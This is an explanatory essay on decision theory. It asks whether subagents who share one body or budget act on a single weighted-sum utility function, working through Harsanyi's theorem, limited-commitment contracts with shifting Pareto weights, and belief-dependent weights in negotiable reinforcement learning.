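# Do shifting Pareto weights stop a group of subagents from acting on one utility function?

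## What does merging subagents into one utility function require?

A subagent is a part of a larger agent, with its own utility function and some influence over what the whole does. The larger agent is a composite, meaning that its choices result from an agreement among its subagents. Families, firms and states fit this description fairly well. Agent theorists also apply it to a single mind, where one part might want to save money and another to travel. Hänni (2023) lists more candidates in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, including a person who acts for their future selves and a person torn between moral theories. Hänni also warns that some wholes may have preferences that they do not hold on behalf of any part, and suspects that the human mind is one of them.

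Suppose two subagents share one body, or one budget. They cannot each go their own way with it, so they have to settle on joint choices. Do those joint choices look like the choices of one agent with one utility function? ("Look like" is the right standard, because an agent can choose as if it maximized a utility function without storing or computing one anywhere.)

The classic answer is the aggregation theorem that Harsanyi put forward to support utilitarian ethics in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). If the subagents and the composite all obey expected-utility theory, and the composite respects unanimous preference among its subagents, then the composite maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. A subagent's Pareto weight is the number that multiplies its utility in that sum. The theorem has a short proof, but it assumes a good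 deal about the composite. Another result reaches a very similar conclusion while assuming almost nothing about the composite, so it matters which result an argument uses.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. An agent is an expected-utility maximizer if there is some way to give outcomes numbers such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such numbers exist whenever the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

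- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

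Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain how utilities are assigned. Suppose someone likes bananas most, coconuts least and strawberries in between. If a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0, the utility of a strawberry is the lowest probability of getting a banana (with a coconut otherwise) that this person would accept in exchange for the strawberry. If that probability is 50%, the strawberry has utility 0.5.

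The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. So the scale doesn't show how much one person's banana matters compared with another's, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add two scales together.

### The theorem

An option is Pareto efficient if no other feasible option is better for one subagent without being worse for another. Harsanyi's theorem uses a related condition on the composite's preferences, and the condition comes in several strengths. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets them out compactly. For two subagents, the premises are:

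1. Each subagent's preferences over all lotteries on some set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms, so that utility functions U1 and U2 represent them.
2. The composite's preferences over the same lotteries also satisfy the four axioms, so that a utility function W represents them.
3. Whenever both subagents are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the composite (Pareto indifference).

It follows that there are numbers w1 and w2 such that

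W = w1·U1 + w2·U2 + constant.

Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign. A composite that aims to frustrate both subagents, with W = −U1 − U2, would satisfy all three premises. If the composite must also like one lottery at least as much as another whenever both subagents do, the theorem gives weights of zero or more. Strong Pareto adds that the composite must strictly prefer the first lottery when both subagents like it at least as much as the second and at least one strictly prefers it. Both weights can then be positive, so neither subagent drops out of the sum.

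The weights need not be unique. If U1 and U2 are the same function, only the total w1 + w2 matters. The weights are unique, up to a common scaling factor, if for each subagent there is some pair of lotteries between which only that subagent has a preference.

A shared pizza example from *Why Not Subagents?* illustrates what the composite's axioms add to the subagents' own preferences. The essay's main claim is that subagents have an incentive to form a single utility function through contracts. John and David both rank sausage first and cheese last. John scores pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1, while David scores anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so respecting unanimity fixes that order but not anchovy's place. Completeness requires the composite to rank anchovy too, and its place depends on the weights. With equal weights, mushroom scores 3, anchovy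 4 and pepperoni 5. Anchovy rises above pepperoni if David's weight is more than twice John's, and falls below mushroom if it is less than half of John's.

### Why the composite has to add

Hänni gives a proof for finitely many outcomes using a little linear algebra, with each utility function written as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If W were not a linear combination of U1, U2 and a constant, some small shift of probability among the outcomes would leave both subagents' expected utilities unchanged but change the composite's. Both subagents would be indifferent to the shift and the composite would not, which contradicts Pareto indifference. So W must be a linear combination of U1, U2 and a constant.

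This is quick, but it doesn't show very clearly why the answer is a sum and not, say, a product. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's argument makes this clearer. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and a coconut is the worst thing either can get. They could face either of two coin flips. In the first, heads gives both of them the fruit they want and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. In both flips, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each of them is therefore indifferent between the flips, so by the Pareto condition the group must be too.

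We can now set the group's utility of "both get coconuts" at zero. By expected utility, the first coin flip is worth half of "both get what they want", and the second is worth half of "only Ann does" plus half of "only Bob does". The two flips are equally good, so satisfying both is worth as much as satisfying only Ann plus satisfying only Bob. This argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob, which the algebraic proof does not need. It also shows that the premises require the group not to care whether its members do well together or take turns, as long as each member's own odds stay the same. Someone who thinks a group should care about this will want to reject one of the premises.

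### The supporting-hyperplane result

Weighted sums also appear in the supporting hyperplane theorem. Each feasible lottery can be plotted as a point, with subagent 1's expected utility on the horizontal axis and subagent 2's on the vertical. If the subagents can randomize between any two options, the set of points is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The efficient points lie on its upper right edge. For each efficient point, we can draw a straight line through it that has the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights. The efficient point maximizes the weighted sum of expected utilities over this particular set. With more than two subagents, the line becomes a hyperplane.

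Che, Kim and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (2020) that every efficient point of a closed convex set maximizes some weighted sum of utilities with nonnegative weights, but a point that maximizes such a sum may be inefficient if a weight is zero. For instance, if all the weight is on subagent 1, (5, 5) and (5, 2) have the same sum, even though (5, 2) is worse for subagent 2. Any point that maximizes a sum with strictly positive weights is efficient, but if the set is curved, some efficient points may not maximize any such sum. When the subagents choose among lotteries over finitely many outcomes, every efficient point does, because the set has flat sides.

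More importantly here, the hyperplane result doesn't use any preferences of the composite. Someone picks an efficient point, by any method, and an observer then infers the weights from it. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, therefore calls the interpretation "post-hoc" and uses the proof to work out, from the outcome alone, how much each party counted. *A fungibility theorem*, which uses the hyperplane result to argue for maximizing a weighted sum of one's values, also distinguishes that result from Harsanyi's theorem, on the grounds that Harsanyi assumes a group that already has a utility function.

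Other writers conflate Harsanyi's theorem with the hyperplane result. The abstract of *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a paper about a machine that acts for several people, credits Harsanyi with showing that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. That is the hyperplane result, which they prove geometrically. The confusion matters little for a single choice of policy, but it matters more when the composite faces several choices, because Harsanyi's theorem gives a single set of weights that applies to every choice problem, while the hyperplane result gives weights for one feasible set at a time.

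### The same two subagents on a wet and a dry Saturday

Suppose a person has two subagents. Subagent 1 wants to write and subagent 2 wants to climb. On a wet Saturday the person can't climb, so they can either write at their desk or go to a museum. On a dry Saturday builders work next door, so the person can't write and can either climb at the crag or go to the museum. In the order (subagent 1, subagent 2), the desk is worth (9, 1), the crag (1, 9) and the museum (3, 3).

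The composite chooses whatever gives the worse-off subagent the highest expected utility, which sounds fair. When it is wet, the composite picks the museum. This is efficient, since the desk, or any gamble between the desk and the museum, would be better for subagent 1 but worse for subagent 2. By the hyperplane result, some pair of weights must therefore explain the choice. The museum beats the desk when 3·w1 + 3·w2 is more than 9·w1 + w2, which happens when w2 is more than three times w1. When it is dry, the composite picks the museum again, and by the same calculation w1 must be more than three times w2. Each choice maximizes a weighted sum, but no single pair of weights explains both.

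Now let the two subagents plan on Friday, with an even chance of rain. They have four plans that involve no further randomizing:

| Plan | Subagent 1's expected utility | Subagent 2's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Museum whatever the weather | 3 | 3 |
| Desk if wet, crag if dry | 5 | 5 |
| Desk if wet, museum if dry | 6 | 2 |
| Museum if wet, crag if dry | 2 | 6 |

Applying the fair-sounding rule on the day gives the plan in the top row, but both subagents prefer the one below it. So a procedure that is efficient in each problem can still be wasteful across problems. As long as both kinds of weather are possible, even if they aren't equally likely, some plan (perhaps a randomized one) is better than the museum for both subagents.

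Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to this composite, because the composite's preferences violate independence. It prefers the museum to both the desk and the crag, so independence and transitivity require it to prefer the museum to a coin flip between the two. But the rule favours the coin flip, which gives each subagent an expected utility of 5. The composite therefore has no utility function W for the theorem to decompose.

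In the discussion under *A fungibility theorem*, one commenter objected that a procedure may pick an efficient option from every feasible set and still need different weights for different sets, so efficiency alone is no reason to maximize one weighted sum. The reply was that the agent should put probabilities on the problems it may face and choose a whole plan for them. All the plans together form one convex set, so one pair of weights supports an efficient plan. In the Saturday case, any ratio of weights between 1:3 and 3:1 supports "desk if wet, crag if dry". The commenter answered, correctly, that different probabilities over the problems would lead to different weights. Still, the reply seems right about the waste, provided that the subagents settle on the plan before they know the weather and then keep to it. Harsanyi's premises don't include this condition or need it, because he assumes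 outright that the group has coherent preferences.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not specify what the weights should be, which is one of the economist Amartya Sen's objections to it. d'Aspremont and Mongin report his argument in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Nobody can determine the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply, he argues, and a formula whose weights depend on the utilities is not the utilitarian rule.

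Part of the trouble is that the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. If subagent 1's utilities are written as 90, 30 and 10 instead of 9, 3 and 1, its weight has to shrink to a tenth for the composite to choose as before. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until the two scales are made comparable. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that Harsanyi saw this in 1955 and accepted that each observer would have a personal weighting. He later proposed choosing the utility functions so that the weights come out equal, but they say no assumption of the theorem justifies this. D'Aspremont and Mongin do get equal weights, by moving to a richer framework and adding an anonymity condition, which requires that swapping the individuals' utility levels make no difference to the group. That condition is natural for a moral observer, but it is less clear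 why two subagents bargaining over a Saturday would accept it.

Sen also questioned whether these utilities measure welfare at all. His objections bear on whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, but they matter much less for whether a composite behaves coherently, because any fixed positive weights are enough for that.

The theorem gives no reason for the weights to change, partly because it concerns a single ranking of lotteries. Hänni suggests reading each outcome as a complete history of the world, but this brings time only into the outcomes. The composite still doesn't choose, observe what happens and choose again. Critch and Russell make a similar complaint, that Harsanyi's setting covers neither decisions that follow new observations nor people with different beliefs. Subagents also can't leave the composite. Each gets whatever the weighted sum assigns to it, and the premises don't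 include what it could get on its own.

In the plan that gives each subagent 5, subagent 2's 5 is an average of 9 and 1, and if Saturday turns out wet, it faces the 1. If it can't back out, the person sits down at the desk, as a single agent with equal weights would. But if subagent 2 could get 2 by refusing to cooperate, then on Saturday morning it would do better to leave the plan it agreed to on Friday. If the subagents foresee this, they have to agree on a different plan, one that each will find worth keeping whatever the weather. It isn't obvious that any fixed pair of weights will describe the best such plan.

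## Why do the weights move when subagents cannot bind themselves?

Subagent 2 could get 2 by refusing to cooperate on a wet Saturday. This is its outside option, or what it would get by leaving the agreement. Under full commitment, the option would not matter, because the subagents could bind themselves on Friday to any plan they liked. Under limited commitment, a subagent keeps to the plan only while staying is worth at least as much to it as leaving.

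Economists have studied planning under limited commitment since the 1980s, mostly for workers and firms, or for villagers who insure each other with no court to enforce their agreements. In their solution, the group still maximizes a weighted sum of utilities after every history, but the weights depend on the history. Whenever the group has to offer a member more to keep it from leaving, that member's weight rises and stays higher even after the member is no longer tempted to leave.

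### The planning problem

Suppose two subagents make joint choices over several periods. At the start of each period, they both learn the current state, such as the weather or whether one of them has an offer from elsewhere. The history is the list of states so far. A plan specifies a joint choice after every possible history.

Subagent i's participation constraint is the condition that its expected utility from staying is never below its outside option. Let v_i be the outside option in the current state, let β be the factor by which both subagents discount each further period, and let E stand for the expectation given the history so far. The constraint is then

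u_i(now) + E[β·u_i(next period) + β²·u_i(the period after) + …] ≥ v_i.

There is one such constraint for each subagent after each history, and a plan that meets all of them is self-enforcing. Given initial weights μ1 and μ2, the problem is to find the self-enforcing plan with the highest value of

μ1 × (subagent 1's expected discounted utility) + μ2 × (subagent 2's expected discounted utility).

If both weights are positive, the solution is constrained-efficient, meaning no other self-enforcing plan is better for one subagent without being worse for the other. The objective stays fixed because the subagents agree on the probabilities and never revise the initial weights they set when they make the agreement. So any later shift in the weights has to come from the participation constraints.

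### From multipliers to effective weights

A Lagrange multiplier is a price on a constraint. It measures how much the best achievable value would rise if the constraint were slightly looser, and it is zero wherever the constraint makes no difference. For a well-behaved problem, maximizing subject to constraints comes to the same thing as maximizing the original objective plus, for each constraint, its multiplier times the amount by which the plan exceeds the required minimum. (Well-behaved means roughly that averages of feasible plans are feasible too, and that some plan meets every constraint with room to spare.)

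*Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 1998) applied this to participation constraints and then rearranged the terms. Subagent i's constraint after each history has a multiplier γ_i, scaled by the probability of that history and the discount factor for its date. For example, subagent 1's utility in period 3 after some particular history appears in the original objective with weight μ1. It also appears in the participation constraints for periods 1, 2 and 3, because the value of staying in a period includes utility from that period and later ones. It doesn't appear in any constraint from period 4 on, since by then it is in the past.

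The discounts and probabilities match up. The period-2 multiplier carries the probability of reaching period 2, and the constraint it multiplies carries the probability of getting from there to period 3, so the product is the probability of the whole history. Dropping this common factor, the coefficient on subagent 1's utility in period 3 is

M1 = μ1 + γ1(period 1) + γ1(period 2) + γ1(period 3).

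This is subagent 1's effective weight. In general, a subagent's effective weight is its initial weight plus all the multipliers on its participation constraints so far. The outside options also appear in the rearranged objective, but as constants that no choice can affect. Koeppl's *Dynamic Contracts* (2014) gives a half-page version of the derivation for a household and an insurer, where only the household can walk away.

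Multipliers are never negative, so an effective weight can rise but never fall. A subagent loses ground only because the other one gains.

Suppose now that each period's choice is how to divide a fixed amount of something, and that extra amounts are worth less and less to whoever gets them. After any history, the best division maximizes M1·u1 + M2·u2. At that division, moving a crumb from one subagent to the other gains nothing, so M1 times subagent 1's marginal utility equals M2 times subagent 2's. In other words,

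(marginal utility of 1) / (marginal utility of 2) = M2 / M1.

The ratio of marginal utilities is the inverse of the ratio of effective weights. If no participation constraint ever binds, every multiplier is zero, the ratio of marginal utilities stays at μ2/μ1, and the composite behaves as in Harsanyi's theorem.

### A three-period example

The following invented example can be solved by hand. Subagents A and B split one unit of a good in each of three periods. Each has log utility, so a share x is worth ln x. Neither discounts the future, and their initial weights are 1:1. Before period 2, a fair coin flip determines whether A gains an outside option worth as much as a 2/3 share in each of periods 2 and 3. A can take this option only in period 2. Whenever the option is unavailable, A would get almost nothing by leaving. B would always get almost nothing if either of them left.

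If A could bind itself, A and B would each get 1/2 in every period. But A cannot, and when the option appears, getting 1/2 in each of the two remaining periods is worth 2·ln(1/2), or about −1.39, to A, while the option is worth 2·ln(2/3), or about −0.81. A would leave, which is much worse for B than giving up part of its own share.

In the branch where the option appears, let γ be the multiplier on A's period-2 constraint. Multipliers accumulate, so A's effective weight is 1 + γ in both periods 2 and 3. B's is 1 throughout. Under log utility, marginal utility is one divided by the share, so shares are proportional to effective weights, and A gets (1 + γ)/(2 + γ) in both periods. A should get only what is needed to keep it in the plan, which is a share of exactly 2/3. γ is therefore 1, and the effective weights are 2:1.

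| | A's share in period 1 | A's share in period 2 | A's share in period 3 | Effective weights (A:B) from period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option appears | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1:1 |
| The option appears | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2:1 |

The period-1 split stays equal because the period-2 constraint depends only on what A gets from period 2 onward. By then, whatever A received in period 1 gives it no reason to stay.

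Period 3 is physically the same on both branches. There is one unit to divide, A has no option worth taking, the utility functions are the same, and no period follows. Yet A gets half on one branch and two thirds on the other, only because of an event in period 2 that no longer affects what is possible.

Compensating A only in period 2, when it is tempted, and returning to equal shares in period 3 would leave B worse off and A no better off. A would need 8/9 in period 2 to do as well as it does with 2/3 in both periods, since 8/9 × 1/2 = 2/3 × 2/3. B would then get 1/9 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 twice, which lowers its utility over the two periods from about −2.20 to about −2.89. Marcet and Marimon make the general point that an efficient plan spreads the compensation over many later periods, while a plan that depends only on current physical conditions has to provide it all at once.

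B also has to be willing to hand over two thirds in period 3, when A can no longer leave. B is willing because it would lose its own third by leaving. B could threaten to leave unless A accepts half, but it would lose by carrying out the threat. B could also ask for an equal split, but A would have no reason to agree, because any change that helps B hurts A. All this assumes that neither party can change the split alone and still have the other's cooperation.

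In period 1, A expects a utility of about −1.79 from the plan and B expects about −2.48. With full commitment and the same initial weights, each would expect −2.08. A's inability to bind itself therefore helps A by about 0.29 and hurts B by about 0.40.

### The updating rule

In the example, the ratio of weights moved once, by just enough to keep A from leaving. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, proved that efficient plans follow the same pattern in a much more general setting. Two households have random incomes of a perishable good and can make transfers to each other. A household that breaks the agreement loses all future insurance and may also suffer a direct penalty, such as social stigma. The relevant ratio is household 1's effective weight divided by household 2's. By the sharing rule, it equals household 2's marginal utility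 divided by household 1's.

Each state has its own interval of acceptable ratios, and the plan updates last period's ratio as follows:

- If the ratio lies within the current state's interval, keep it.
- If it lies below the interval, raise it to the bottom end. Household 1 is then just indifferent between staying and leaving.
- If it lies above the interval, lower it to the top end. Household 2 is then just indifferent.

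The ratio stays the same if it lies in the current state's interval, and otherwise moves as little as possible to enter it. In the three-period example, the ratio rises from 1 to 2 when the option appears, because the interval for that state starts at 2. The period-3 interval is very wide because neither party can do anything useful alone. It contains both 1 and 2, so the ratio stays at 2 instead of returning to 1.

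The rule began as a theory of wages, where it has a simple proof. Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, consider a worker who dislikes risk and a firm that is indifferent to it. Suppose a contract lowers the wage from this month to the next, even though the firm would still stay next month at a slightly higher wage. The firm could move a little pay from this month to next month, just enough to leave the worker equally well off overall. Because the worker prefers smooth pay, this would lower the firm's expected cost. Next month the worker would have more reason to stay than before, and the firm would still be willing to stay. The original contract was therefore inefficient. An efficient wage thus falls only when the firm would otherwise leave and, by the same argument in reverse, rises only when the worker would.

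Ligon and colleagues stress that ratios outside an interval can still be feasible. In the example, B could keep the ratio at 1 in period 2 by promising A a share of 8/9 in period 3, and A would stay. But this plan would be worse for B, for the same reason that a lump of compensation in period 2 would be.

Under limited commitment, the weights can eventually stop moving. If the parties are patient enough, the intervals for all the states have at least one ratio in common, and the plan eventually settles permanently on such a ratio. If the intervals have no ratio in common, the ratio keeps moving.

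*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993) studies the long run for two people whose random incomes always add up to one. If they can sustain any perfect insurance, every efficient plan converges to perfect insurance. If they can't, each person's expected utility keeps fluctuating, and its long-run distribution is the same whatever the two were promised at the start. In the paper's example, each person has an even chance of receiving all the income each period, utility is the square root of consumption, and β is 0.5. For the person who receives the income, sharing equally forever is worth about 1.41, while keeping it and never sharing again is worth 1.5, so perfect insurance fails. It becomes possible once β reaches about 0.59. When perfect insurance fails, the initial weights matter less and less over time, and the weights that explain the composite's choices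 come to depend on the history of temptations.

Consumption data from three Indian villages provide some evidence that real groups behave this way. Ligon and colleagues used the data to compare three models. The first assumed full risk-pooling, with a constant ratio. The second assumed limited commitment but no memory, so the ratio returned to its initial value whenever possible. The third used the updating rule, and its predictions matched actual consumption best in all three villages. It could explain how households' consumption responded to their incomes, but it predicted the distribution of consumption less well, since richer households consumed less than it predicted. These results support the updating rule as a description of some villages, but they don't show whether parts of a mind follow the same rule.

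### Why the plan has no ordinary Bellman equation

The usual tool for planning over time is the Bellman equation. It says that the value of being in a state is the highest achievable sum of today's payoff and the discounted expected value of tomorrow's state:

V(state) = max [payoff today + β·E V(state tomorrow)].

An agent whose problem has this form needs no memory beyond the current state. Its best choice is the same function of the state every time, however it got there. (If past choices matter physically, say through savings, the savings are part of the state.)

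With participation constraints, this equation no longer holds, because what the composite can do today depends on what it will do later. In a later draft of *Recursive Contracts*, Marcet and Marimon (2009) write out the Bellman equation one would expect for the planning problem and explain why it fails. In the three-period example, a Bellman equation in the physical state, with weights of 1:1, would have the composite split the unit equally in period 3 on both branches. The best self-enforcing plan splits it equally on only one of them, so no function from physical states to choices can describe this plan.

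Marcet and Marimon's remedy is to count the effective weights as part of the state. Let W(s, M) be the value of continuing from physical state s with effective weights M = (M1, M2) carried over from the past. In the compact form that Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, use for a partnership, the new equation is

W(s, M) = min over M′ ≥ M, max over choices, of [the sum over i of M′_i·u_i − (M′_i − M_i)·v_i] + β·E W(s′, M′).

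Here M′ holds the updated weights and s′ is the next state. The maximization picks the best joint choice for given weights, and the minimization enforces the participation constraints. If subagent i's expected utility from staying is below v_i, raising M′_i lowers the sum of the bracketed expression and the continuation value, so the minimization raises the weight until staying is worth as much as leaving. If staying is already worth more, M′_i stays at the old weight, which is the lowest value allowed. In period 2 of the example, with M = (1, 1) and the option available, the solution is M′ = (2, 1).

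After that, the composite can forget how the coin landed and that A once had an outside option. In period 3 it still needs to know that the weights are 2:1. Marcet and Marimon (2009) point out that a planner who reoptimized would continue the original plan if it used the updated weights, but would choose a different one if it used the initial weights. The 1998 paper describes time inconsistency as the temptation to reset the accumulated multipliers to zero.

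Kocherlakota records the same information as the expected utility still owed to one party. In period 3 of the example, the composite could remember "A is owed ln(2/3)" instead of "2:1" and would make the same split. The two records are usually, but not always, interchangeable.

### When the weights leave the choice open

In the Saturday case, suppose that subagent 1 can get 2 by refusing to cooperate when it is dry, subagent 2 can get 2 by refusing when it is wet, and the initial weights are 1:1. If both could fully commit, they would choose the desk when it is wet and the crag when it is dry, and each would have an expected utility of 5.

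On a wet Saturday, the plan chooses the desk, worth (9, 1), with probability p and the museum, worth (3, 3), with probability 1 − p. Subagent 2 expects p + 3(1 − p). Its constraint requires at least 2, so p can be at most 1/2. With equal initial weights, the desk has the higher weighted sum, so the best plan sets p to 1/2, and the subagents expect (6, 2). The multiplier on subagent 2's constraint is 2, so the effective weights are 1:3. On a dry Saturday, the subagents' roles are reversed. The best plan gives the crag and the museum an even chance, the expected utilities are (2, 6), and the effective weights are 3:1. On Friday, each subagent expects 4.

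No fixed pair of weights explains this plan. With weights of 1:3, the person would go to the crag for certain on a dry day, and subagent 1 would refuse.

Even the effective weights don't fully determine what to do. At 1:3, the desk scores 9 + 3 = 12 and the museum scores 3 + 9 = 12, so every mixture of the two is equally good. Only the even mixture gives subagent 2 exactly the 2 it needs, and the weights alone don't identify that mixture. Marimon and Werner analyse the same problem in a partnership where utility is proportional to consumption. Once the two partners' weights are equal, every division of the output has the same weighted sum, and a planner who knows only the weights may give one partner everything forever, which violates the other's participation constraint. They solve this by keeping track of the promised utilities as well as the weights. The problem doesn't arise with log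 utility, because each ratio of weights determines a single division.

The timing of the randomization also matters. Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2025), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, note that Marcet and Marimon's method can fail when averages of feasible choices aren't feasible, and show that suitable versions of it work again once the planner can use lotteries. They distinguish lotteries that people commit to before the draw from lotteries whose current outcome people see before they act. On the wet Saturday, the even mixture needs commitment before the draw. If the coin lands on "desk", subagent 2 would refuse, because it gets a utility of 1 by complying and 2 by refusing. So the plan worth 4 to each subagent works only if they can bind themselves before the flip and stay bound until they have acted on the result.

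If they can't do even that, and there are no later Saturdays on which to compensate the loser, they can't choose the desk on wet days or the crag on dry ones. The person goes to the museum whatever the weather, and each subagent gets 3.

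## Do weights also move when promises are fully binding?

In the examples so far, the weights moved because a subagent could leave. The derivation of those weights assumed that the subagents agree on every probability and discount the future at the same rate. If either assumption fails, an efficient plan will usually shift weight from one subagent to the other even under full commitment. Both subagents accept the shift when they make the agreement, and the composite carries out one plan from start to finish, so a moving weight is not by itself a sign of incoherence.

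### Subagents who disagree about the weather

Suppose A and B will split one unit of a good tomorrow, after seeing whether it rains. As before, a share x is worth ln x to whoever gets it, and the initial weights are 1:1. Rain doesn't affect the good. A thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, and B thinks it is 0.2.

If they split the good equally whatever the weather, each expects a utility of ln(1/2), or about −0.69. If instead A gets 4/5 when it rains and B gets 4/5 when it doesn't, A expects 0.8·ln(4/5) + 0.2·ln(1/5), or about −0.50, and so does B, by symmetry. Both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the weather.

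The 4/5 comes from the objective that they maximize beforehand, in which each subagent's expected utility uses its own probabilities:

μ_A·[p_A(wet)·u_A(wet split) + p_A(dry)·u_A(dry split)] + μ_B·[p_B(wet)·u_B(wet split) + p_B(dry)·u_B(dry split)].

Only two of these four terms involve the wet split, so the best wet split maximizes

μ_A·p_A(wet)·u_A(wet split) + μ_B·p_B(wet)·u_B(wet split).

After rain, A's effective weight is 1 × 0.8 and B's is 1 × 0.2, a ratio of 4:1. After a dry morning, the ratio is 1:4.

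Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved the general rule for a machine that acts on behalf of two players over many periods. In an efficient plan, each player's initial weight is multiplied by the probability that player assigned to all the machine's observations, given its actions. The machine must also use each player's own beliefs to estimate a choice's value to that player. If the players share all their beliefs, both weights are multiplied by the same number, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

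Critch and Russell use a cake to show that no fixed weights can do as well as a deal that depends on the cake's colour. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20 from half a cake, 30 from a whole one and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one, each expects 27, while halving the cake gives each 20. A machine with fixed weights would look at the cake and then maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 the machine halves it, and above 2/3 Alice gets it all. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, and the machine could choose between them by colour, but either Alice or Bob would still expect at most 20.

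All this assumes that A and B still disagree after learning each other's beliefs. If B learns that A is confident of rain, B might suspect that A has seen a forecast. Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own any further, and calls this assumption critical. It seems reasonable for two countries with rival theories of the world, but it is harder to defend for two parts of one mind, which presumably have access to much the same evidence.

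Critch's proof also bears on coherence, because it shows that a plan is efficient for A and B exactly when it is optimal for a single agent facing an imaginary problem. In that problem, an unseen coin is tossed, with chances that match the initial weights. If it lands on A's side, the world works as A believes and the agent's utility function is A's. Otherwise, B's beliefs and utility function apply. In the rain example, the agent initially gives A's side a probability of 1/2 and raises it to 0.8 when it rains, which is equivalent to weights of 4:1. So the plan has an ordinary Bellman equation, unlike plans with participation constraints, as long as the state includes the agent's beliefs about the coin.

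The coin is fictional. It ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about what is worth pursuing, and Critch notes that many people would consider this a type error. Critch also suggests that someone whose mind worked this way might experience a shift in the weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

### A machine that settles a bet

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small program of this kind that moves around a grid representing a frozen lake on behalf of two principals. The principals want it to reach different goals. Principal 1 believes every move works as intended, while Principal 2 believes each move has a 0.2 chance of slipping to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers computed an approximately optimal policy for the combined problem and ran it in each principal's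 version of the world.

In the world without slips, the program first headed for principal 2's goal, then turned towards principal 1's by the ninth frame, after eight moves without a slip. Eight such moves have a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under principal 2's model and 1 under principal 1's, so the ratio of weights had shifted by a factor of about six in principal 1's favour. In the slippery world, the first move slipped. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and the program went to principal 2's goal.

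The researchers then estimated how the losing principal would view its prospects by running 100 simulations from each position under that principal's own beliefs. Principal 2 expected a good result until the turn at frame 9, when its expectations fell sharply. Principal 1's expectations collapsed at the first slip. One toy environment can't show how real parties would behave, but it does show when a party might want to back out. Desai and colleagues point out that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating, so a plan that relies on bets needs the commitment this section assumes.

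### One probability for the whole composite

A and B disagree about rain, but we can still write their joint objective as expected utility under a single probability measure. Choose any probability q that gives both kinds of weather a positive chance, and define

V(split, wet) = [μ_A·p_A(wet)·u_A(split) + μ_B·p_B(wet)·u_B(split)] / q(wet),

with V(split, dry) defined in the same way. The original objective is then equal to

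q(wet)·V(wet split, wet) + q(dry)·V(dry split, dry).

This is the expected value of V under q. The q's cancel, so every choice of q leads to the same behaviour. The catch is that V depends on the weather as well as on the split. Here are two versions for the rain example, where a is A's share and b is B's:

| q(wet) | V when wet | V when dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6·ln a + 0.4·ln b | 0.4·ln a + 1.6·ln b |
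| 0.9 | 0.89·ln a + 0.22·ln b | 2·ln a + 8·ln b |

The first row describes an agent that thinks rain is as likely as not. The second describes one that is nearly sure of rain but cares far more about what happens when it's dry. Both choose the same splits. We usually infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, on the assumption that a prize is worth as much to them in one state as in another. Without that assumption, beliefs and tastes can no longer be told apart, and nothing the composite chooses can reveal how likely it thinks rain is. (Critch's imaginary coin corresponds to setting q to the weighted average of the two beliefs. That is a natural choice, but the composite's behaviour doesn't single it out.)

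Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, states that any probability can be swapped for another that rules out the same states if the utility in each state is multiplied by the ratio of the old probability to the new. Mongin thinks that accepting this much freedom would "take off the edge of the doctrine" of Bayesian rationality. Mongin also tries a compromise due to Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, who let utility depend on the state but pin down the agent's probabilities by asking what it would prefer if it held certain other probabilities. Conflicts between Bayesian rationality and respect for unanimity then return, though deriving them requires stronger technical assumptions.

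### Can the composite have beliefs of its own?

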